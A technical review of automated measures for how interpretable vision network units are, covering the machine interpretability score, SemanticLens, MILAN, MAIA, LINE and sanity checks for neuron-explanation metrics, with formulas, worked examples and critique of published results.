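$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-), \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-)$$

The maximal query should lean towards the maximal references more than the minimal query does, so $\Delta_+$ should exceed $\Delta_-$. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the margin between them into a probability of choosing correctly, and the score is the average over 20 trials:

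$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha(\Delta_+-\Delta_-)\big), \qquad \mathrm{MIS}=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}p_i$$

The subtractions remove the effect of general resemblance. If one query looks a little like almost every photograph, its similarity to both sets rises equally and the margin stays the same.

The score averages probabilities instead of counting correct choices, so it also depends on how clear each choice is. If the maximal query were the better match by only a tiny margin in all 20 trials, the unit would score just above 0.5, although an observer who always picked the better match would be right every time.

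### The value of α

The constant $\alpha$ controls how quickly the probability moves away from 0.5 as the margin grows. Zimmermann and colleagues set it to 0.16, using a random 5% of the units with human scores, so that the machine scores covered roughly the same range as the human scores. It is the only number they fitted to the human data, so there is little room for overfitting.

The formula as printed cannot produce the reported scores with this value. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the margin is at most 4 and the score is at most $\sigma(0.16\times 4)$, or about 0.65. The paper reports network averages between 0.80 and 0.91, and averages of 0.99 for the easiest units. The same formula and value appear in an earlier workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024).

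Dividing by 0.16 instead of multiplying would give plausible numbers. A margin of 0.22 would give a probability of 0.80, and a margin of 0.74 would give 0.99. The division is an inference from the reported scores, and neither version of the paper describes $\alpha$ as a divisor.

Whether the margin is multiplied or divided by 0.16 matters to anyone recomputing the scores, because it can change how units rank. Suppose one unit has a margin of 0.6 in half its trials and zero in the rest, while another always has a margin of 0.25. Multiplying puts the first unit slightly ahead, at 0.512 to 0.510. Dividing puts the second clearly ahead, at 0.83 to 0.74, because the sigmoid flattens out and large margins add little.

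### Elimination and mixed references

The formula gives credit for ruling out the wrong query, as the following trial shows:

| Query | Similarity to maximal references | Similarity to minimal references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Minimal | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 |

The maximal query is no closer to the maximal references than to the minimal ones. The margin is still 0.30, which gives a probability of 0.87 if $\alpha$ is a divisor. Rearranging the terms separates the contributions of the two reference sets:

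$$\Delta_+-\Delta_- = \big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^-,E^+)\big]+\big[s(q^-,E^-)-s(q^+,E^-)\big]$$

In this trial, the first bracket is 0.10 and the second is 0.20, so two-thirds of the margin comes from the minimal references. If the minimal query's similarities were 0.40 and 0.70 instead, the first bracket would be zero and the maximal references would contribute nothing, but the probability would still be 0.87.

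The control with middle-ranking references showed that people can also answer by elimination, so a machine score that includes elimination may predict human scores better. But close agreement with human scores cannot establish that a unit's maximal images explain the unit, because both scores can reflect elimination. A score that kept only the first bracket would depend on the maximal references alone.

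Averaging similarity over the references puts some polysemantic units at a disadvantage. Suppose four of the maximal references show cats and five show cars, and the maximal query shows a cat, with a similarity of 0.7 to the cats and 0.2 to the cars. Its mean similarity is 0.42, compared with 0.7 if all nine references showed cats. A person might easily match the query to the four cats. Using the highest similarity instead of the mean would better approximate this, but a single accidental match could then decide a trial.

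The score also depends on which images DreamSim rates as similar. According to *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations*, people judge similarity partly by scene layout, the subject's location and camera pose. A measure fitted to such judgments could rate two photographs as similar because both are close-ups with a central subject, even if the unit responds to something else.

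### Agreement with human scores

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the score with the human results from the nine-network study and found a correlation of 0.80 across individual units. Human scores are uncertain because each comes from only about 30 answers, so even a perfect measure could not reach a correlation of 1. To estimate the limit, the researchers repeatedly simulated 30 answers per unit, using the unit's measured score as the probability of a correct answer. This gave a noise ceiling of 0.82. The ceiling is only an estimate because the simulation treats each measured score as exact, but it leaves little visible room for improvement. The researchers acknowledge that showing a new measure is better might require more human data.

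Across networks, the correlation was 0.98, and the rank correlation was 0.94. These figures sound more impressive than the correlation for units, but they are weaker evidence. The researchers also tried two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS, which use features from early ImageNet classifiers:

| Similarity measure | Correlation across units | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | about 0.5 | 0.98 |
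| DISTS | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| DreamSim | 0.80 | 0.98 |

LPIPS is much worse than DreamSim at predicting which units people understand, yet it does just as well across networks. A high correlation across networks is therefore weak evidence that a measure is good. Much of the correlation may also come from differences in how hard the queries were. The human dataset contains 14 experimental conditions because the researchers had tested two of the nine networks in several settings, and scores were much lower in the harder settings than in the ordinary ones.

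The score also worked across networks when feature visualizations replaced the photographs as references. The correlation was 0.95, even though the researchers kept the value of $\alpha$ they had chosen for photographs.

A more demanding test was to predict human scores before collecting them. The researchers used GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. In each network, they selected the 42 units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest from those that people had not yet judged. The easiest units averaged 0.99 in both networks, while the hardest averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. The researchers then had 236 new participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge these units.

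People did best on the units with the highest machine scores and worst on those with the lowest, with the randomly chosen units from the earlier study in between. Both differences were significant, and the human scores were close to the predicted ones. This is strong evidence that the machine score can be used to find units that people will understand or struggle with. The correlation of 0.85 on the new data is less informative than it looks, because comparing only the two extremes tends to produce a high correlation even if the measure cannot distinguish between units in the middle.

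### Results for 835 networks

Once a computer has run a network over ImageNet, the score costs little to compute. The program stores one DreamSim vector per image, and each comparison then only requires looking up two vectors. Zimmermann and colleagues put the cost of their experiments at about 1,000 hours on graphics processors and estimate that human testing on the same scale would cost more than $1 billion. (That figure matches the cost per unit of the nine-network study. Their cheaper estimate for testing all of GoogLeNet implies about $250 million.)

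Almost all the networks came from timm, a public library of vision models, and all had at least some training on ImageNet. Their averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet had the highest, which supports its reputation as unusually interpretable.

The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every network, so most of the variation came from the worst ones. In the networks with the widest spread, the scores formed two groups, one similar to those in other networks and one only slightly above chance. The four networks with the widest spread were ResMLP and GMixer models, which mix information between positions using simple layers instead of convolution or attention. None of these four is among the nine networks with human scores, so nobody has confirmed that people find the low-scoring units equally hard.

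Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores. The paper's plot gives a correlation of −0.54 and its text gives −0.5, so accuracy accounts for between a quarter and 30% of the variation. The human study had found no such relationship, but nine networks with scores close together could easily have hidden one. The relationship also leaves many exceptions, as these examples from the paper's list of the best compromises show:

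| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalization | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 Small | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 88.1% | 0.864 |

The second network is 12 points more accurate than GoogLeNet but scores only 0.007 lower. (Two other entries in the list, 0.985 and 0.39, fall outside the reported range of averages and must be misprints.) Many of the 835 networks are variants of one another, so they provide less independent evidence than 835 unrelated networks would.

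### Depth and width

How easy a unit was also varied with its depth in the network. Scores started high in the first layers, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily after that and dropped again in the last tenth. Wider layers, which have more units, tended to score higher, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

The strength of these trends depends on how the data are grouped. For the main figures, the researchers sorted layers into 30 bins by depth or five bins by width and calculated correlations between the bin averages. An appendix gives the correlations without grouping:

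| Comparison with MIS | Bin averages | Ungrouped |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, convolutional and linear layers | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Depth, batch normalization | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Depth, layer normalization | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Width, convolutional and linear layers | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Width, batch normalization | 0.41 | 0.06 |

Averaging removes most of the differences between layers in the same bin, so the first column shows the general trend and the second shows how well depth or width predicts an individual layer's score. A correlation of 0.26 means that width accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. Later convolutional layers are usually wider too, so some of width's apparent effect could come from depth. The researchers see a hint in their results that widening layers could make a network more interpretable. Testing this would require training networks that differ only in width.

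### Sparse autoencoder features

Zimmermann and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on two layers. In a GoogLeNet layer whose units already averaged 0.91, the autoencoder features scored about the same. In a ResNet-50 layer whose units averaged 0.854, an autoencoder with ten times as many features as units reached 0.922. Autoencoders may therefore help most where the original units are hard to understand.

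If many images tie for a feature's lowest activation, the comparison could be unfair in either direction. Drawing the minimal references at random from the tied images would make elimination harder than it is for ordinary units, while taking them in file order could make it very easy.

### Scores during training

To see how interpretability develops, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and computed the score after each one. The average score was above chance even before training. It rose to about 0.93 after the first epoch, mainly because of the later layers, and then declined for the rest of training as accuracy improved.

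The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, because these quickly improve its predictions. For example, blue in an image makes a fish more likely. They think these features are then replaced by more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise. Example images for some of the units whose scores fell most fit this explanation, but the researchers selected those units for their large drops and did not measure complexity directly.

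The untrained network's score shows that a unit can be easy to predict without having learned anything. The researchers found that many of its units depended heavily on colour. Random weights can make a unit respond more to red images than to blue ones, and an observer could easily sort the queries by colour. A high score therefore does not mean a unit is useful to the network.

Zimmermann and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model of human interpretability could serve as a training target, and they later proposed finding a differentiable approximation of the image-similarity score so that networks could be trained on it. An approximation is needed because training adjusts weights in small steps, whereas the set of extreme images changes abruptly when one photograph overtakes another in the ranking. Even with an approximation, a network could raise its score by filling its layers with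 colour detectors. The researchers warn that networks optimized for the score could do well on it while their workings remain obscure to people.

### Measures that use only the top images

Other automated measures do without query images. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, take the images that activate a unit most and, in convolutional networks, crop each to the part that contributed to the activation. A general-purpose vision network, DINOv2 by default, then turns the crops into vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$. *Clarity* is the average cosine similarity between all pairs:

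$$I_{\text{clarity}}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

*Polysemanticity* measures whether the images fall into distinct groups. An algorithm divides the vectors into two clusters, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and the measure compares their sums:

$$I_{\text{poly}}=1-\cos\Big(\sum_{v\in C_1}v,\ \sum_{v\in C_2}v\Big)$$

Clarity and polysemanticity are both useful because two units can have the same clarity but different polysemanticity. Suppose one unit's top ten images are five cats and five cars, with a similarity of 0.7 within each group and 0.1 between them. Another unit's images all share a vague theme, with a similarity of 0.37 between every pair. Both units have a clarity of 0.37, but the first has a polysemanticity of 0.87, while the second, split into two equal clusters, has a polysemanticity of 0.26.

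Without minimally activating reference images, neither measure can give credit for answers reached by elimination. But neither tests whether the images help anyone predict the unit's activation on a new image. If all the most activating images show birds, clarity will be high whether the unit responds to birds, feathers or blue sky.

The user study has the same limitation. To test clarity, Dreyer and colleagues asked people which of two sets of images had a clearer theme and how easy a single set was to understand. To test polysemanticity, they asked how many themes people saw. In a third experiment, people picked the odd one out of three sets, two of which came from the same unit. The computed measures correlated above 0.74 with people's answers, and the polysemanticity measure matched those answers better than clarity alone. In the odd-one-out task, comparing the vectors gave the right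 answer over 97% of the time, compared with 85.6% for people.

The researchers computed these correlations from 218 of 306 sets of results, after removing participants who did poorly on control questions. Removing careless workers is reasonable, but some of the exclusion rules favoured results that agreed with the measures. The control questions on polysemanticity used units with especially high computed clarity as examples of a single theme, so people who disagreed with the clarity measure were more likely to fail. In the odd-one-out experiment, the researchers also removed results in which confidence did not fall as expected when the sets looked more alike. Only 59 of the 108 results in that experiment remained.

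### Disagreements between measures

Results from SemanticLens and the machine interpretability score suggest different effects of training on interpretability. Using SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained longer and to higher accuracy had clearer units than the standard version, and that small, less accurate convolutional networks tended to be less interpretable. However, GoogLeNet, which is small and relatively inaccurate, had the highest machine interpretability score of the 835 networks.

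One likely reason is that Dreyer and colleagues examined only the layer before the output, while Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over almost the whole network. Units near the output can become specific to one class, which makes their top images look alike, even as units elsewhere become harder to understand. The effect of longer training also varied within the SemanticLens study, where clarity fell when the researchers trained several networks, including another ResNet-50, on a subset of ImageNet for up to 400 epochs.

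Dreyer and colleagues also tried changing the training procedure. Penalising total activity in the layer before the output raised clarity and lowered polysemanticity in almost all their networks. Randomly switching off units during training made the units of VGG-13, a plain convolutional network, clearer but more redundant. One unit had responded to both feathers and sunsets, but its counterpart in the new network responded only to flamingo feathers. The researchers evaluated these changes with their own measures, so it is still unknown whether people would predict the new units' activations more accurately.

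Automated measures can also disagree with people. In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) compared three methods that highlight the pixels behind a network's decision about whether a face looked happy or angry. They showed 62 people only the highest-ranked pixels, starting with 5% of the image and increasing to 60%. People consistently recognised the emotion best with a method called guided backpropagation and worst with plain gradients. When the network classified the same masked images, no method was clearly best, and plain gradients sometimes came first.

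This result is compatible with the validation of the machine interpretability score. Biessmann and Refiano's automated measure recorded whether the network could still classify a masked face, which may not depend on what a person can recognise in it. Zimmermann and colleagues gave their program the same task they gave people, and it used a similarity measure fitted to human judgments. The earlier result is a reason to validate each automated measure against people on the task where it is meant to replace them.

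Whether sparse autoencoder features appear better or worse than the original units can depend on the measure. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* compares the two in several layers of a DINO network, using photographs of birds. The original units scored higher on a measure of monosemanticity, but the autoencoder features did better on an automated test of how well a language model can predict activations from a verbal description.

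## Scoring verbal descriptions against extreme images

A verbal description can replace the reference images in a two-choice test. The observer reads a word such as "feathers" instead of studying 18 photographs, then picks which of two query images activates the unit more. People and programs usually write such descriptions after looking at a unit's most activating images, so the same ranking of images can be used both to write a description and to test it.

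A description should be tested on different images from those used to write it. Suppose a unit responds to dogs, and its top 15 photographs all happen to show dogs on grass. "Dogs on grass" fits those photographs perfectly, so testing on them would not reveal the mistake. Testing on the next 15 would reveal it if only half of them showed grass. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) recommends separate datasets for writing and testing for this reason.

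### Learning from people's descriptions

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) trained a program called MILAN to describe units as people do. They took each unit's 15 most activating images and masked everything except the regions where its activation was in the top 1%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then wrote what the visible regions had in common. Three people described each of about 20,000 units from seven networks, including image classifiers, a vision transformer and image generators.

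The researchers used these descriptions to train a captioning model, which takes the masked images and produces a phrase. To favour specific phrases over ones that would suit almost any unit, MILAN scores each candidate description $d$ as

$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2\,\log p(d)$$

Here $p(d \mid E)$ is the estimated probability that a person would use $d$ for the image regions $E$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use it for any unit. For example, suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.02 for these regions and 0.01 in general, while "dogs' snouts" has a probability of 0.015 for these regions and 0.0001 in general. "Animals" ranks higher under the captioning model alone, but "dogs' snouts" ranks higher after the correction, with a score of −2.36 against −2.99.

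Hernandez and colleagues used BERTScore to measure how well MILAN's descriptions agreed with people's. BERTScore compares two texts using a language model's vectors for their words, so different wordings of the same idea can match. On four networks left out of training, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for *Network Dissection*. Later captioning models trained on the same data did only slightly better. *DeViL* (2023) reports average scores of about 0.38 for two of them and 0.36 for MILAN.

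This evaluation used new units, but MILAN and the human annotators described the same images for each one. The score therefore measures whether MILAN summarises a set of images as people do, and it will be high even if both make the same mistake about the unit. Hernandez and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check rather than direct evidence that the descriptions are useful. MILAN also made mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, such as describing brass instruments as "noodle dishes".

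Another of their experiments is better evidence that the descriptions contain information about the units. The researchers trained a classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct class name printed in the corner, and tested it on photographs with random names. They used MILAN's descriptions to find 300 units that seemed to respond to text. Accuracy on the misleading photographs was 58.8%, and deleting 13 of these units raised it by 4.9 percentage points. Deleting units chosen without the descriptions raised it by less than one point.

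### Matching images to words

*CoSy* (2024) points out that MILAN's dependence on a large set of human descriptions limits its use on other kinds of data. CLIP-Dissect (2023) avoids this dependence by using CLIP to measure how well each word in a list fits each image in the probing dataset. It combines these scores with the unit's activations and returns the word that best fits the strongly activating images, after correcting for common words much as MILAN does. The default list contains 20,000 common English words, according to *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota et al., 2026).

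A single word is not always enough to describe what a unit responds to. Hernandez and colleagues show a unit that responds to grass near animals but not to grass without them. "Grass" and "animals" both describe its top images, but an observer couldn't learn from either word that the unit doesn't respond to an empty lawn.

FALCON, also from 2023, uses images from both ends of the ranking. It crops the most activating images to the relevant region and uses CLIP to find words that fit the crops. It then removes words that also fit the least activating images, because something that appears in both sets, such as sky, is unlikely to explain the difference between them. But if the most activating images show birds against the sky and the least activating ones show kitchens, "sky" stays on the list even if the unit responds only to feathers.

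Describe-and-Dissect, published in 2025, uses a captioning model to describe crops of the most activating images. A language model summarises the captions into candidate descriptions. An image generator then produces pictures from each candidate, and the method compares how strongly they activate the unit. The language model receives only the captions, so it cannot recover details they omit. Zaigrajew and colleagues also argue that the crops can be hard to recognise and can lead to broad descriptions such as "various perched creatures".

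### An agent that runs experiments

Top images may not be enough to choose between two descriptions. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) therefore gives the vision-language model GPT-4V tools for experimenting on a unit. The agent, MAIA, can retrieve the unit's 15 most activating ImageNet validation images, generate or edit images, and measure the unit's activation for each one. It returns a long description and a short label. In one experiment reported in MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, adding a bow tie to a picture of a human face increased a unit's activation. Photographs of people wearing bow ties could not have separated the effect of the tie from that of the face.

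The researchers tested MAIA on 100 units from each of three networks. Human experts described a quarter of the units using the same tools as MAIA. For each description, GPT-4 wrote prompts for seven images that should activate the unit and seven that should not. For a description about masks, the first group might include a Venetian mask and the second a red bus. A unit with descriptions from MAIA, MILAN and an expert therefore had 42 prompts.

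Another copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts that best matched each description and the seven that matched it least. The researchers generated images from these prompts and measured the unit's activations. If a description is good, the images from the best-matching prompts should activate the unit strongly and those from the worst-matching prompts should not. By this measure, MAIA did better than MILAN in all three networks and often about as well as the experts.

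The test compares descriptions only on images that the descriptions suggested. For example, one GoogLeNet channel responds to both cats and cars. If MAIA, MILAN and the expert all described it as responding to cats, the strongly activating prompts would all be about cats, and the test would not reveal that cars were missing. Held-out images from the unit's ranking would be more likely to include cars.

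Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 artificial units from an object detector, so that the correct description was known. Some responded to one thing, some to either of two things, and some to one thing only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the correct description alongside two others and chose the closer match:

| Comparison | Share of choices for the first |
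|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 73% |
| Human expert against MILAN | 83% |
| MAIA against human expert | 53% |

The last result is best read as a tie, because the experts described only about 21 of the artificial units, too few to establish a three-point lead. The paper gives a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points, but one that small would require nearly a million independent judgments.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4V is an early vision-language model. The researchers found that MAIA needed human supervision to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from too few images. Its image tools sometimes did not produce the images it specified, and its descriptions improved with a better image generator.

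Running experiments also takes a lot of compute. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls MAIA impractical for a sparse autoencoder with thousands of features, but practical once another method has narrowed them down to a handful.

### Repeated proposals

LINE, introduced by Zaigrajew and colleagues, is a simpler and more limited search than MAIA's. It starts with ten ImageNet class names: the five whose photographs activate the unit most on average and five chosen at random. A language model uses these names and their scores to propose a new concept of one to three words. An image generator makes five pictures of the concept, and the unit's average activation on them is the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and LINE returns whichever concept scored highest overall.

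For one unit, the search began with names such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting". On average, the language model supplied the winning description for 25% of units. For the rest, the winning description was one of the original class names.

The researchers evaluated LINE with the benchmark from *CoSy*, which generates images from a description and compares their activations with those of ordinary photographs. Its main score, the AUC, is the probability that a generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. The researchers tested 100 units from a late layer of each of six networks and compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect and INVERT, which chooses from ImageNet class names. A bug affected Describe-and-Dissect on the two transformers, so the last column gives averages for only the four convolutional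 networks.

| Method | AUC, all six networks | AUC, four convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.83 |

LINE has an advantage in this comparison because it and the benchmark both generate images with Stable Diffusion XL. LINE keeps the concept whose generated images activate the unit most, and the benchmark then gives higher scores to concepts whose new images from the same generator activate the unit strongly. This is a milder form of the problem with testing "dogs on grass" on the original photographs. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods, so the shared generator explains only part of its lead.

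The benchmark also tends to reward descriptions that are too narrow. If a unit responds to all dogs, pictures of dalmatians will activate it strongly, and "dalmatians" may score as well as "dogs". The researchers thought the summary "table-based exercise" captured what the weightlifting unit had learned more generally, but it scored lower than "weightlifting". Keeping only the best concept for a polysemantic unit can leave out its other meanings. When the researchers checked the descriptions against activations on the whole dataset, LINE still came first on average, but with a correlation of only 0.047.

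Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with other automated methods, not with people, so their results do not show whether LINE's descriptions are better than those a person would write.

### Predicting held-out images from text

The most direct test would give an observer only a description and ask which of two held-out images activates the unit more, with one image from each end of the ranking. No published experiment on vision units appears to have done this with people. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) points out that most studies with human raters have shown them a unit's most activating images and asked how well a description fits. The large two-choice experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues explained units with pictures instead of text, and Colin and colleagues collected written descriptions but didn't ask anyone to predict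 activations from them.

A few studies have run similar tests with machines. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), a model describes a feature from up to five of its most activating samples, each an image with text. It then identifies which held-out samples match the description, from a mix of strongly activating and random ones. In early results, adding heatmaps to the samples typically raised the model's F1 score, which penalises missed and false matches, by about 0.2. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows examples in which activations predicted from a description resemble the real ones.

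*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* contains the newest comparison between people and a machine. Its method uses five of the ten images that most activate a sparse autoencoder feature to write a description of the feature, then tests the description on the other five mixed with five random images. A captioning model writes a caption for each square in a four-by-four grid over each image. A language model then predicts the feature's activation in each square from the caption and the description, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

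The researchers also asked 16 people to describe two features and predict their activations:

| Feature | Language model | People, average |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 (±0.15) |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 (±0.31) |

The researchers conclude that the language model described features and predicted activations better than people did. The evidence for better predictions comes from only two features, and the evidence for better descriptions is weaker. Most participants also identified the features as branches and water, so the language model's advantage probably came from the prediction step. Giving the same observer the human and machine descriptions in turn would show which were more useful.

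The two features were also unusually easy. Across 27 combinations of network, dataset and autoencoder, the language model's average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. A low score may mean that the captions left out the relevant detail, rather than that the feature is hard to describe. The captions did carry some information, though, since shuffling them in one combination reduced the average score from 0.35 to about zero.

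Six of the 20 test images in the survey did not activate the feature at all. The researchers analysed them separately, because a correlation is undefined when all the actual values are the same. The language model correctly predicted no activation for four of the six, and seven of the 16 participants were right about all or nearly all of them. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others, which suggests that detail is especially useful for recognising when a feature is absent.

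### Counterexamples and easy contrasts

Images with low activations can show that a description is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng give the example of a unit that responds only to pets. If raters see only its most activating images, "animal" fits them as well as "pet" does. A photograph of a bear that does not activate the unit would show that "animal" is too broad, but a photograph of a bus would not.

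How much a vague description is penalised therefore depends on the low-activation image. Suppose a unit responds to dogs and the high query always shows one. In the dataset, 12% of photographs show dogs and 40% show animals of any kind, including dogs. An observer who knows only the description picks the image that fits it and guesses if both do:

| Description | Low query shows no animal | Low query is a random photograph | Low query shows another animal |
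|---|---|---|---|
| "Dogs" | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| "Animals" | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The vague description "animals" scores 100% when the contrast is easy. Against random photographs it scores 80%, which could still look good, especially if the study did not test a better description. Only low queries that show other animals reveal that the description does not help predict which animals activate the unit.

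Many of the tests above use easy contrasts. The MAIA evaluation compared masks with buses and flowers, while *CoSy* and *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* used random images. Oikarinen and colleagues ran two basic checks on such scores, testing whether they fall when a description becomes much too narrow and when it becomes much too broad. They found that tests combining top images with random ones fail at least one of these checks.

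Using the least activating images instead of random ones does not necessarily make the test harder. The least activating images may show plain walls or open water, which almost any description of a dog unit would exclude. They may also contain something that suppresses the unit, which a description of what excites it would not cover.

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, accounted for suppression by describing each end of the ranking separately. They worked with models of neurons in the macaque visual cortex and used captions of the 15 most and 15 least activating ImageNet images. They left out the low end for neurons whose activations were heavily skewed towards a few high values, since the lowest images of a mostly silent neuron are arbitrary.

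Each description was tested by generating new images from it and adjusting their position, size and rotation to suit the neuron. The table gives the share of neurons for which at least one of these images produced a response in the top or bottom 5% of responses to natural images. The baseline applies the same adjustments to random images.

| Brain area | Description of | Generated images | Random images |
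|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | High activations | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | Low activations | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1 | High activations | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | Low activations | 56.6% | 23.5% |

In V4, the descriptions of low activations worked as well as those of high activations, so the least activating images shared a pattern that words could capture. In V1, they often failed, perhaps because precise orientations and spacings are hard to put into words. The criterion is lenient, since one successful image is enough and the top 5% of 1.2 million images includes 60,000. It also does not test whether a description is too narrow, because an image can strongly suppress a neuron even if the description covers only one of many things that suppress it.

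Edited images make harder contrasts, as in the occlusion test, because the two pictures differ in little besides the edit. In MAIA's bow-tie experiment, only a description that mentions the tie would help an observer choose between them. Zaigrajew and colleagues made similar pairs by editing a photograph to remove the object LINE had named. Removing a volcano and a steam train reduced the activations of two units to nearly zero. In other cases, the editing program left the object in place or introduced visible artefacts, so it was unclear whether the description was wrong or the edit had failed.

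## Scoring verbal descriptions over the whole range of activations

A description that fits a unit's most activating images may also fit thousands of images that leave the unit inactive. To check, researchers have to compare the description with the unit's activations across the whole probing dataset. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues set out a framework for this comparison and used it to test 18 ways of scoring a description, most of them from published studies. Only five reliably gave lower scores to descriptions that were much too broad or much too narrow.

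### Recall, precision, overlap and correlation

The framework computes every score from two lists of numbers, each with one entry per image. The first, $a$, contains the unit's activations. The second, $c$, records whether the description applies to each image, according to dataset labels, human raters or a model.

Some scores first reduce both lists to yes or no. Let $A$ be the set of images that activate the unit strongly, such as the top 0.2%, and $C$ the set of images that the description fits. Then

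$$\text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|C|},\qquad \text{overlap}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}$$

Recall is the share of strongly activating images that the description fits. Precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the unit strongly. Overlap is the intersection over union that *Network Dissection* uses. Correlation keeps the actual values instead of reducing them to yes or no:

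$$r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

where $n$ is the number of images, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each list.

In most human studies, raters see only the top images, so they provide $c$ only for the images in $A$. This is enough to calculate recall but none of the other scores.

As an example, suppose a unit outputs 1 for the 50 Dalmatians in the ImageNet validation set and 0 for the other 49,950 images. Suppose also that 20,000 of the images show animals, including 6,000 dogs:

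| Description | Images it fits | Recall | Precision | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dalmatian" | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| "Dalmatian puppy" | 10 | 20% | 100% | 20% | 0.45 |
| "Dog" | 6,000 | 100% | 0.83% | 0.83% | 0.09 |
| "Animal" | 20,000 | 100% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.04 |

Raters who saw only the top images would give "animal" full marks, although 399 out of 400 animal photographs do not activate the unit. Precision has the opposite weakness, because "Dalmatian puppy" gets full marks despite being too narrow. Only "Dalmatian" gets full marks on overlap and correlation.

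Plain accuracy, the share of images for which the description correctly predicts whether the unit is active, is even less useful here. A description that fits no image in the dataset, such as "unicorn", would still be right 99.9% of the time because the unit is almost always inactive.

### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two kinds of error into tests that any score should pass. They started with the best available description of a unit and the list of images it fits, then changed the list in two ways, each of which should lower the score. In the *missing labels test*, they removed a random half of the images from the list, as if the description were too narrow. In the *extra labels test*, they added random images until the list was twice as long, as if the description were too broad.

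They ran the tests on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in every case. The table gives the share of real units for which selected scores fell:

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
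| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | No |
| AUC as used by *CoSy* | 53% | 100% | No |
| Correlation, top and random images only | 88% | 60% | No |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Overlap | 94% | 100% | Yes |

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, always ranks descriptions in the same order as overlap, so the five passing scores produce only four different rankings.

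The AUC in the fourth row is the probability that an active image fits the description better than an inactive one, with ties counting as half. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the nine-network study by Zimmermann and colleagues as roughly measuring an AUC, with a set of images in place of a description. In the Dalmatian example, "animal" has an AUC of 0.80, although its correlation is only 0.04. An explanation can therefore do well in a two-choice test even if it is far too broad.

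Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If a unit is active on a share $\gamma$ of images and a description fits it perfectly, doubling the list lowers accuracy by only $\gamma$ (0.001 for the Dalmatian unit), but it lowers overlap by 0.5 however rare the concept is.

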